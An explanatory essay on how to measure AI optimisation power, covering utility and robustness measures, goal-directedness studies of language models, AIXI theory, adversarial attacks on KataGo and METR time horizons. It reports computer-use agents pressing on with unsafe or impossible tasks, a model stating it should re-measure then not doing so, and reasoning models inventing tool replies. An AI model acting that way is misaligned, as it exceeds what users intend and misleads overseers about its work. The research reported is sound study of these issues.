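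It also gives no way to measure efficiency. Dividing bits by the resources used favours optimisers that stop searching almost at once. Choosing the best of 10 answers earns about 3.5 bits, or 0.35 for each answer written. Choosing the best of 1,000 earns 10 bits, or 0.01 for each answer, because each further bit takes twice as many answers as the one before. It is better to compare optimisers given the same resources, but someone still has to decide how many hours of a chemist's time are equivalent to one hour of a data centre's.

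Yudkowsky concedes that nobody will be able to calculate exact figures for the vast majority of real problems, but he defends the measure as a standard to approximate, like ideal reasoning with probabilities. The opening post of *What is optimization power, formally?*, a 2014 discussion, criticises Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for not defining the term beyond relating it to how fast a system improves and how strongly it resists improvement. An earlier critic of the measure replied that it works well as an informal concept if nobody takes it too literally, which still seems fair.

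### Measuring value or robustness instead

The obvious answer to Armstrong is to measure how much better an outcome is, which requires numerical values as well as a ranking. These values could come from an agent's choices between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if those choices satisfy four consistency conditions, the agent behaves as if it were maximising the average of some numerical utility. For example, an athlete who is indifferent between a certain silver medal and a 70% chance of gold with a 30% chance of nothing values silver at 70% of the way from nothing to gold. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, uses the theorem to explain why theorists treat agents as maximising something.

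The zero point and the unit of utility are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. It is therefore meaningless to say that one outcome has twice the utility of another. But this fraction doesn't depend on the units:

(utility achieved − utility of acting at random) / (best possible utility − utility of acting at random)

One measure of an optimiser's power is 0 for random behaviour and 1 for the best possible result. The shortfall from the best result is called regret, which one reply in the 2014 discussion recommended as an alternative to bits. The measure can also account for limited resources if 1 stands for the best result that any program could reach in, say, ten seconds.

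Measuring an optimiser against the best possible result requires knowing what that result is. Nobody knows it for chess, let alone for medical research. A language-model agent also has no list of utilities that researchers can look up, and its choices may not be consistent enough for them to infer one.

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint instead defines an optimising system as one that tends towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting states, even if something disturbs it on the way. For example, a builder who loses a day to rain still finishes the house. The system doesn't need to contain a separate optimiser, so a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl qualifies. Samengo had described goals in a similar way in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017), using the example of a football that can start anywhere in the stadium and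 ends up in the net.

The strength of such a system could depend on how wide a range of starting states it can reach its target from, how large a disturbance it can overcome, and how easily someone can give it a new target. A thermostat is easier to retarget than the ball in the bowl, because someone only has to turn a dial rather than reshape the bowl. These properties are closer than a bit count to what people worry about, that attempts to stop a powerful AI would fail.

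Robustness depends on the kind of disturbance. A thermostat copes with an open window, but Levine points out that if someone wires it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will make a cold room colder and colder. To succeed after changes like that, a system has to keep track of what causes what. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that makes this precise in a simplified setting with a known utility. Any agent that does nearly as well as possible across a large family of such changes must behave in a way that reveals an approximately correct causal model of its surroundings. The theorem makes breadth of robustness a sign of understanding, but nobody has a natural way to combine a thermostat's tolerance of draughts and an agent's tolerance of rewiring into one measure. Measuring an optimiser's power by its robustness therefore still requires choosing which outcomes to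 count, and also which disturbances.

### Goal-directedness and what it looks like in language models

A system can have great abilities and not use them, so some researchers measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is right to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Its measure is how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

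They illustrate it with a mouse that has cheese on its left or its right with equal probability. Random guessing predicts each move with 50% confidence. If the mouse always runs to the cheese, assuming that it wants cheese predicts every move, and the mouse scores ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If it runs to the cheese only 80% of the time, the best prediction based on that goal is also 80%, and the score is:

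0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + ln 2 ≈ 0.19 nats

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. In more complicated settings, MacDermott and colleagues predict, for every level of competence, the most random behaviour that would reach it. That way they assume nothing about the system except its goal and competence.

The measure was tested only in a small simulated grid with a cliff. The score fell towards zero as the behaviour became more random. It also fell when the goal area was enlarged, since reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying to. The measure has serious limits as a test of language models. It requires running many different behaviours in the environment, which may be impractical outside small examples. It also depends on what the observer thinks the goal is about. Any system whose actions follow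 fixed rules gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly those actions, so a chatbot's score for goals about its own text would mean little.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, defined goal-directedness as the share of its relevant ability that a model actually uses:

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its ability − random result)

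This resembles the utility fraction, except that the model's own ability replaces the best possible result. Suppose two blocks picked at random make a 15 cm tower on average, and a model that can measure blocks well enough to build a 17 cm tower builds one of 16.5 cm. It scores 1.5/2, or 0.75. Any model that does its best scores 1, even if it is weak.

Everitt and colleagues estimated models' abilities by splitting each job into parts and testing the parts separately. In one job, a model was given three to five simulated blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. Each measurement was off by about 10%, so a careful builder would measure each block several times and take the average. In March and April 2025 they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model measured blocks fewer times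 when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block more than once, then built the towers without doing so.

The goal-directedness scores differed from task performance. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than other models when it also had to work out which arrangement to build. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a real property of the models. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only a little.

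These models are now far behind the best, and stacking blocks is a narrow test. The study excluded models that reason at length before acting, because they often invented the simulator's replies. A low score may also reflect another goal that the developers trained into the model, such as keeping answers short.

In a different test, language models look too goal-directed. *Just Do It!?* (2025) reports how agents that operate a computer handled tasks that were impossible, contradictory or unsafe, such as creating a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition (disk space that a computer uses as extra memory). On average, the agents showed an intention to continue in 80.8% of cases. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, at 63.3%, and it carried out the undesirable action in 38.9%. This doesn't contradict the results with blocks, because an agent can be careless about how it does a job and still never question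 whether to do it. "Goal-directedness" therefore covers at least two properties, effort and stubbornness, which may not increase together.

#### Looking inside the model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and internal workings of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has published. They gave it text maps of grids and asked it to move to a goal one step at a time. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

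They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another set of grids, where two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time in these grids, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key.

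An observer who saw only the model's moves might not be able to tell whether it was seeking keys for their own sake, had misjudged where the goal was, or had learned from other games that keys are usually worth having. To help separate ability from aims, Arghal and colleagues trained small programs called probes to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with approximate positions for the model and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map. A model that walks the wrong way because its internal map is wrong may still be pursuing the goal. Using probes is an advance on judging by moves alone, though the study covered one small model in a world where it could see everything.

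Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither approach can make goal-directedness objective. Levine gives one reason to take them seriously, which is that many combinations of goals and beliefs lead to the same behaviour, so nobody can recover both from behaviour alone without further assumptions. A mouse that ignores a door may not want the cheese behind it, or may believe that the door is locked. The objection is strongest against claims to have found a system's one true goal. It matters less for the work of Everitt and colleagues, who set the goal themselves and measure only how much of its ability a model uses to pursue it.

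### What can be compared today

Comparisons are sound when systems do the same task, with the same resources, against the same baseline. Best-of-n sampling can express the difference between two models as a number. If one answer from a new model beats one from an old model 91% of the time, the new model does as well on that test as the best of ten answers from the old one. This method works only over a limited range. Distinguishing a 99.9% win rate from a 99.99% one takes many thousands of comparisons, and if the old model would never find a proof in any practical number of attempts, no value of n describes the new model's advantage.

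Time horizons measure tasks in hours of human work, which avoids the problem of counting outcomes. Levine treats them as a stand-in until someone has a proper definition of agency. DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence needs no scale, because it depends only on whether a system outperforms a specified group of people under specified conditions. Neither measures how much more powerful a general system is than a narrow one.

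A usable measure of general power would need agreed tasks with agreed weights, including some tasks that the developers could not have prepared for. It would have to fix each system's time, money, computing power and access to tools, and measure both how valuable and how rare the results were. Some tasks should include opponents who try to interfere, because a plan that works only when nobody resists poses little threat. The scoring would also have to stay reliable for performance above the human level. Nobody has such a measure, so the claim that an AI system would be a thousand times as powerful as humanity has no definite meaning.

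## What theory says about the strongest possible optimiser

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their definition is exact, but nobody can calculate an agent's score. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had already described. No computer could run AIXI, but its mathematics gives some idea of what a perfect learner could do and where it would fail.

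### The Legg–Hutter score

Legg and Hutter describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and earns a reward if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess. Because the reward defines the goal, almost any game, test or job can serve as an environment.

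The score of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could simulate, including ones that involve chance. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so they don't need a separate rule for how much to weight future rewards.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. (These bits measure the length of a description, whereas bits of optimisation measure how rare an outcome is.) A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A random string of the same length almost never has a description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment whose shortest program is 10 bits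 long counts 1,024 times as much as one whose shortest program is 20 bits long.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward a preference for simplicity.

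The weights also give low scores to narrow systems, even those that achieve a great many bits of optimisation in a single field. Deep Blue scores very low because it earns a high reward in chess but very little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats that action. The crude program scores higher because it earns a little reward in a vast number of simple environments.

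*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force. Simplicity is a sensible guide for choosing between explanations, but it doesn't follow that a test should give the most marks for performance in the simplest worlds. Describing a hospital takes a very long program, so skill at running one adds almost nothing to the score. Genewein and colleagues recognise that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in our world, but point out that a shorter list would need strong assumptions about which worlds to include.

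Nobody can calculate the score because nobody can calculate K. A program shorter than the best one found so far may still be running, and there is no general method to tell whether it will ever finish. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the score as computable only asymptotically, so a calculation can approach the true value without reaching it. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) reports that researchers have used rough approximations to rank simple systems.

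### How AIXI learns and plans

AIXI combines a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s with the ordinary theory of rational choice. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) explains how AIXI works.

AIXI begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis. It gives each hypothesis a starting weight of 2^(−l), where l is the length of the hypothesis's program in bits. After each observation, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to that observation. It then considers every sequence of actions it could take and every way the environment could respond, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

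A coin illustrates the updating. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, a 3-bit program for a fair coin and an 8-bit program for a coin that always lands heads. Their starting weights are 1/8 and 1/256, so the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of the fair coin. The coin then lands heads six times in a row. This has a probability of 1/64 if the coin is fair and 1 if it always lands heads, so the new odds are:

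32 × 1/64 : 1 × 1 = 1 : 2

The simpler hypothesis started five bits ahead, but six heads supplied six bits of evidence against it, so the more complicated hypothesis now has a probability of two-thirds. The chance of another head is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 5/6. A single tail would rule out the more complicated hypothesis.

AIXI uses these probabilities to plan. Suppose an agent thinks there is a one-third chance that a lever gives a reward of 1 every time and a two-thirds chance that it never gives any, while a button always gives 0.4. With one turn left, the agent should press the button, because the lever gives only 0.33 on average. With ten turns left, it should try the lever first. If the lever works, the agent will get 10 in total, and if it doesn't, the agent can switch to the button and get 3.6. The average is about 5.7, compared with 4 from pressing the button every time. AIXI therefore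 explores when it expects exploring to increase its total reward, without anyone having programmed it to be curious.

Solomonoff proved a guarantee for the predictive half. If a computable process generates the data, the predictor doesn't need to be told what kind of pattern to look for. Its squared errors, measured against the true probabilities and summed over an infinite future, total at most about 0.35 × K(μ), plus a constant. For a process whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the limit is about 350 however long the sequence lasts, so the errors must shrink towards zero.

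No such guarantee holds for an agent that acts. Hutter imagines two worlds in which the first action determines all future reward. In one, action A brings the maximum reward forever and action B brings none, and in the other the reverse is true. However intelligent it is, an agent that doesn't know which world it is in may make a mistake that it can never correct.

Learning by action can also be slow. In Hutter's example, exactly one of many possible answers earns a reward, and nothing distinguishes it in advance. If the answer is a random 20-bit password, any agent may have to make about a million wrong guesses, and each extra bit doubles the possible number of errors. AIXI is therefore the best agent only on average, under its own weighting of environments. A less intelligent agent can do better by luck in a particular environment.

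### Why AIXI is not a building plan

AIXI can be defined in one line, but running it would require considering infinitely many hypotheses and answering questions that no program can always answer. Hutter notes that a program could make a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's choice, but this would take extremely long, and nobody could tell whether the guesses had settled yet.

Hutter's bounded version of AIXI, called AIXItl, uses only programs that are at most l bits long and run for at most time t on each turn. It runs all of them, and each outputs an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. A bad program could be chosen because it overestimates its reward, so Hutter admits only programs for which there is a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that they never overestimate. By Hutter's standard, AIXItl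 does at least as well as any program it admits.

AIXItl has about 2^l programs to try. For programs of 100 bits, roughly the length of a 12-letter word stored as text, that is about 10³⁰. A computer that ran a billion billion programs a second would need about 40,000 years to choose a single action. AIXItl must also check every possible proof before it starts, which Hutter expects to take even longer. He concluded that a direct implementation would be possible, at best, in toy environments.

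AIXItl complicates the claim that nobody knows how to build a superhuman general optimiser. Hutter argues that if any program can outperform human intelligence and justify its choices with provable estimates, AIXItl can outperform human intelligence too, though its running time is longer by an "unfortunately very large" constant factor. In that limited sense, people have had instructions for such an optimiser for more than twenty years, but no way to carry them out with existing computing power. The theory counts against the idea that a machine would need some unknown ingredient no matter how much computing power it had. But Hutter acknowledges that evolution may have stored information in human genes that a simple algorithm would take far too long to rediscover.

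His encryption example shows how different learning from little data can be from computing quickly. Anyone who can factor a certain large number into its two primes can read messages encrypted with RSA, a widely used method. The rule for decrypting them is short, so AIXI could learn it from very little data, and AIXI has unlimited computing power to apply it. A real computer could be programmed with the same rule and still take far too long to find the primes. AIXI's success at a task is therefore not evidence that a machine people could build would succeed.

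Joel Veness and colleagues built a much smaller approximation, called MC-AIXI-CTW. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that the program replaces Solomonoff's predictor with context tree weighting, an efficient way of combining many simple models that predict from recent history. To plan, it samples some possible futures instead of examining all of them. It played only simple games. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory with thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately tell engineers how to design a modern engine, and note that the theory has had little influence on modern AI.

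### Flaws in the ideal

#### The choice of language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Theorists use an idealised computer called a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, but there are infinitely many such machines, each with its own language. The choice of machine hardly matters for prediction. A fixed-length translator can convert programs for one machine into programs for another, so changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant.

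Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of universal machine can greatly affect how AIXI behaves. They take any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing, and construct a machine that gives most of the starting weight to a world where everything is normal as long as the agent does nothing, but any other action brings zero reward forever. AIXI then assigns this world a probability close to 1, so it does nothing and never gets evidence that the world is different.

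The proof works with an arbitrarily small positive number ε. If ε is 0.01, AIXI gives the peculiar world a probability of about 99%, and that probability stays the same as long as AIXI obeys. AIXI will consider disobeying only if the reward it expects from doing nothing in an ordinary world falls to 1% of the maximum or below. Leike and Hutter call machines like this unnatural, but it is hard to find a rule that excludes them. Requiring a short translator between the strange machine and an ordinary one may not work, because at this value of ε the strange machine needs only seven extra bits to run ordinary programs, and a translator in the other direction can also be fairly short if the imposed behaviour is simple. The rule would also require someone to choose the ordinary machine.

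The Legg–Hutter score has the same problem. On some machines, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can, and an AIXI built for a different machine can score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence. Their results remove the proof that an AIXI built on a sensible machine would behave intelligently, but they don't show that it would behave stupidly.

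Extra exploration helps. Tor Lattimore designed an agent that sometimes tries actions AIXI would avoid, and its average performance approaches the best possible on any machine. However, it has to take actions it believes are very likely to be disastrous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap it can't escape, because even the best possible behaviour earns very little there. Genewein and colleagues instead suggest training an approximate predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible, so that real data would partly replace the starting weights.

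#### An agent outside its own world

AIXI also treats itself as separate from the world. Its hypotheses cover only computable environments, and AIXI is not computable, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI. It can't consider that its actions might damage its own hardware, or that it might meet another AIXI. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's 2019 work on embedded agency is about agents that are part of the world they act in, as all real agents are.

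Hutter gives the example of a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stops for good, before it has had a chance to learn that it should recharge. He thinks such a robot would need to start with some knowledge of how to survive, as animals do.

Other agents make the problem harder. If two agents are each trying to predict the other, each prediction depends on the other. To address this, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, propose an agent whose hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent itself, so it predicts its own actions along with what it will observe. Its predictions converge on the truth if the real universe is among its hypotheses. AIXI does not meet this condition in any world that contains another AIXI.

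To meet it, they use reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. The oracles sometimes answer at random to avoid contradiction. With an oracle, the agents can predict one another consistently.

Self-prediction can also change what the agents do. Suppose two identical copies must each choose whether to cooperate. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they don't, but if only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Under classical game theory, neither copy should cooperate, because each gets more by refusing, whatever the other does. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe treat their own choice as evidence of what the other copy will choose. They therefore expect 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they refuse, so they cooperate. The preference for short programs supports this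 reasoning, because a universe with two copies of one agent takes far fewer bits to describe than a universe with two unrelated agents.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence in this way, since choosing to cooperate doesn't cause the other copy to cooperate. The proposal makes the ideal more coherent but no easier to build, because no ordinary computer can serve as a reflective oracle.

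### Whether training on text approximates AIXI

The theory may be more closely connected to language models than its history suggests. Genewein and colleagues think training on text approximates Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which is the predictive half of AIXI.

Their argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. Developers train a language model by penalising it more heavily the lower the probability it gave to the word that came next. The penalty is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 10 bits for a probability of 1/1,024. The total penalty is approximately the length of the text when compressed using the model's predictions. A better predictor can therefore compress the text more, and Solomonoff's predictor is the ideal that such compression approaches.

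A network can learn to make the right predictions without listing any hypotheses. Suppose developers train one on millions of sequences of coin tosses, where 32 of every 33 sequences come from fair coins and one comes from a coin that always lands heads. After six heads in a row, the network minimises its average penalty by giving another head a probability of 5/6, the same answer that AIXI's updating produced in the example above. With enough training, the network can learn to give this answer directly, instead of comparing the hypotheses for each new sequence. In principle, training on data from a wide enough range of programs could bring a network arbitrarily close to Solomonoff's predictor.

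AIXI also has to plan, but Genewein and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that the predictor could do most of what AIXI does, leaving comparatively little for a separate planner.

Genewein and colleagues give several reasons why their argument is inconclusive. It assumes that the network is large and flexible enough to represent a nearly ideal predictor, and that the training method is powerful enough to find that predictor. They also consider it an open question how closely today's agent software, or the planning that models learn through reinforcement learning, approximates AIXI's planning.

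A system can also approach an ideal in theory without getting near it in practice. A network might need a thousand times as much data for each further improvement and still satisfy the theory. Internet text is mostly written by humans, so it covers a tiny and unusual part of the range of environments that the theory requires. A perfect predictor of human writing would also reproduce human mistakes, because predicting the next word in a flawed proof means predicting the flaw. Better decisions would have to come from planning or other training.

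The argument is therefore more useful for answering an objection than for making a forecast. The theory gives a reason to doubt some critics' view that predicting text is the wrong kind of task to produce general intelligence, because prediction over a wide enough range of data is half of what the ideal agent does. The theory doesn't indicate how large a network would have to be, or whether anyone could afford to train it.

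### Limits on any optimiser

Even the most powerful optimiser would have limits. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds, and for each kind the table adds an example and a question the limit leaves open.

| Kind of limit | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | No signal travels faster than light, and erasing information takes energy | How much a system can achieve with the energy it has |
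| Real time | A trial of a drug against ageing takes years if nobody can simulate its effects | Whether a quick blood test could predict the result |
| Manipulation of matter | Building a factory takes time and materials | Whether a design exists that needs far less of both |
| Ignorance | No instrument measures the present state of the air exactly | How much foresight a particular plan requires |
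| Computational complexity | Every known method for some scheduling problems takes impractically long in the worst case | Whether ordinary cases, or nearly perfect answers, are easy |
| Logic | No program can work out, for every other program, whether it will ever stop | Whether one particular program will stop |

Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, according to Landauer's principle. If AIXItl erased just one bit for each program it tried, getting through all the 200-bit programs at room temperature would take the whole output of the Sun for nearly 400,000 years. No improvement in chips could therefore make exhaustive search practical for programs of any useful length.

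But that calculation doesn't rule out getting the same result in another way. Evolution and human engineers have both produced useful programs or designs without trying every possibility. Limits from complexity theory similarly don't rule out other methods, since they often concern the hardest cases. A delivery company can also save money with a route 1% longer than the shortest, even if finding the shortest would take centuries.

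Genewein and colleagues say the limits do not easily settle whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular feat, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the climate to its pre-industrial state. A limit rules out a feat only if somebody can show that the feat requires more energy, time, information or computation than the limit allows. Showing this takes a few lines of calculation for exhaustive search over long programs, but nobody knows how many experiments a cure for ageing would take, how long they would have to last, or whether a cure exists.

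## How far today's systems are from general superhuman performance

AI systems already outperform every human at some tasks. By late 2026 these tasks included board games and parts of mathematical research. However, a model that could solve a famous open problem might still misread a simple request. Most of the superhuman results come from fields where a computer can easily check an answer.

### Superhuman performance in narrow fields

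In 2017, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. It combines a neural network with a search. For each position, the network gives every legal move a probability, p, and estimates the result, v, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The search uses these numbers to decide which lines of play to explore, mostly following moves that look strong but also trying some it has explored less. During training, it explored 800 lines before each move. The share of those lines that began with a given move, π, is usually a better guide to the move's strength than p, because the search has looked ahead.

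AlphaZero plays the game out against itself in this way, and the rules determine the result, z. Apart from a small term that stops the network's weights from growing too large, training reduces:

(z − v)² − Σ π ln p

The first part trains the network to predict who will win. If it rated a position at 0.2 for the side that went on to win, this part is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second part brings the network's first guesses closer to the moves the search chose. A better network makes the next search stronger, which produces better games to learn from. After about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero played chess better than Stockfish, one of the best engines of the time.

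Self-play training depends on judging each game with very little time or effort. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself in its full training run. If a person had needed one minute to decide who had won each game, the judging alone would have taken 84 years of continuous work. AlphaZero also needed a separate network for each kind of game, so its chess network could not play Go.

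AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies a similar loop to computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic test that scores it. AlphaEvolve gives a language model some of the best programs so far, and the model proposes changes. AlphaEvolve then tests each new version and keeps the good ones for the next round. This resembles natural selection, except that the mutations come from a model trained on a large amount of code.

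One of AlphaEvolve's discoveries was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous method, which follows from work that Volker Strassen published in 1969, needs 49. The saving grows with the size of the matrix, because a computer can treat a large matrix as a 4 × 4 grid of smaller ones and repeat this until only single numbers are left. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has five such levels, so the new method needs (48/49)⁵, or about 90%, of the multiplications the previous one did. On a collection of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about three-quarters and improved on it in about a fifth.

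AlphaEvolve is much broader than AlphaZero, since it has also worked on chip design and on scheduling jobs in Google's data centres. But someone has to write a test for every new problem, which its developers named as its main limitation. A program can count an algorithm's multiplications and confirm that its answer is right in a fraction of a second, but nobody can write a similar test of whether a constitution is good.

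Even with a perfect checker, a system can have serious weaknesses. KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, and it is far stronger than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, though not by playing Go well. It let KataGo form a ring around some of the opponent's stones, then gradually surrounded the ring, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned the trick and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program.

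Attempts to repair KataGo have had limited success. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024): extra training on positions that contained such rings, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different kind of network. Each helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91%, 81% and 78% of games respectively, mostly with variations on the same trick.

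A high win rate is therefore weak evidence of how well a system plays in positions that ordinary opponents never reach. These rings had rarely appeared in KataGo's own games, so learning to handle them would have done little to improve its results. People might similarly find a simple way to defeat a system that was superhuman on average at many more things. But the researchers found KataGo's weakness by playing huge numbers of games against a copy that could not adapt. People facing a dangerous system for the first time might have no copy to practise on, and might not be able to try again if they failed.

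### How METR measures the length of tasks

General systems don't have a single score like a chess rating, but METR's time horizon is the closest thing to one in wide use. It gives the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's researchers find out how long people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then run the models on the same tasks. A simple curve relates a model's chance of success to the task's length:

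chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the horizon at 50% success, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's figures for GPT-5, which give a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points imply that k is about 0.8. With that value, GPT-5 would complete about 66% of one-hour tasks and 27% of eight-hour tasks. Its horizon at 99% success would be about half a minute, but a curve fitted to a limited set of tasks can't support such a precise estimate at its far end.

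A 50% success rate is useful to a programmer who can run each attempt and throw away the failures. It is much less useful for running a payroll, where an unnoticed failure may cost more than the successes save. The horizon also depends on which tasks METR includes. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR used a revised set of tasks and estimated the same model's 50% horizon at 214 minutes, more than an hour longer than its earlier estimate.

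By May 2026 the best models had reached the limit of what the test could measure, and METR warned that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model succeeds at nearly everything in the test, there are too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate drops to half. A handful of longer tasks doesn't help much, because if a model completes four out of five, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 28% to more than 99%. Adding more long tasks is expensive because it means paying skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one. The alternative is to estimate how long the tasks would take them.

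METR extended the test in November 2026 with an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the estimates of how long the longest tasks take people are double the true times, the horizon measured with those tasks is also about double its true length.

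Equal multiples on this scale are not equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It used a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each pupil together, without the usual assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for the models than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the usual assumption held fairly well, which gives some support to METR's method but doesn't establish whether the relationship will hold for tasks that take months.

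The November update also included tasks that are harder to score. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who had argued that AI is a normal technology, welcomed the more creative tests and said the results didn't surprise him.

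These tasks were chosen for their relevance to AI research, so they are a small sample of the work that requires judgement. However, Faisal writes that OpenAI found a similar gap in its own data, and Naam argues that because benchmarks need automatic scoring, they favour tidy tasks over the kind people do at work. A test of tidy tasks could measure performance on those tasks accurately and still overstate how much of a job the model can do.

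### Benchmarks that models have nearly exhausted

ARC-AGI-3 is the ARC Prize Foundation's test of how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar puzzles. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and it may also manage what the model keeps in its context as it works. The higher score came from a "Provider Adapter" harness that rival developers could not use.

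The standard score is better for comparing models, because every model gets the same help. The higher score is better evidence of what a complete system can do. It also bears on whether developers can make up for a network's weaknesses with the software around it, since a change of software closed nearly all of the remaining gap here. The foundation found that Astra needed, on average, 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did.

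But the foundation does not consider a near-perfect score proof of AGI. Its puzzles are closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A shop manager who repeats last year's sale, by contrast, may get a different result because a competitor has opened across the road.

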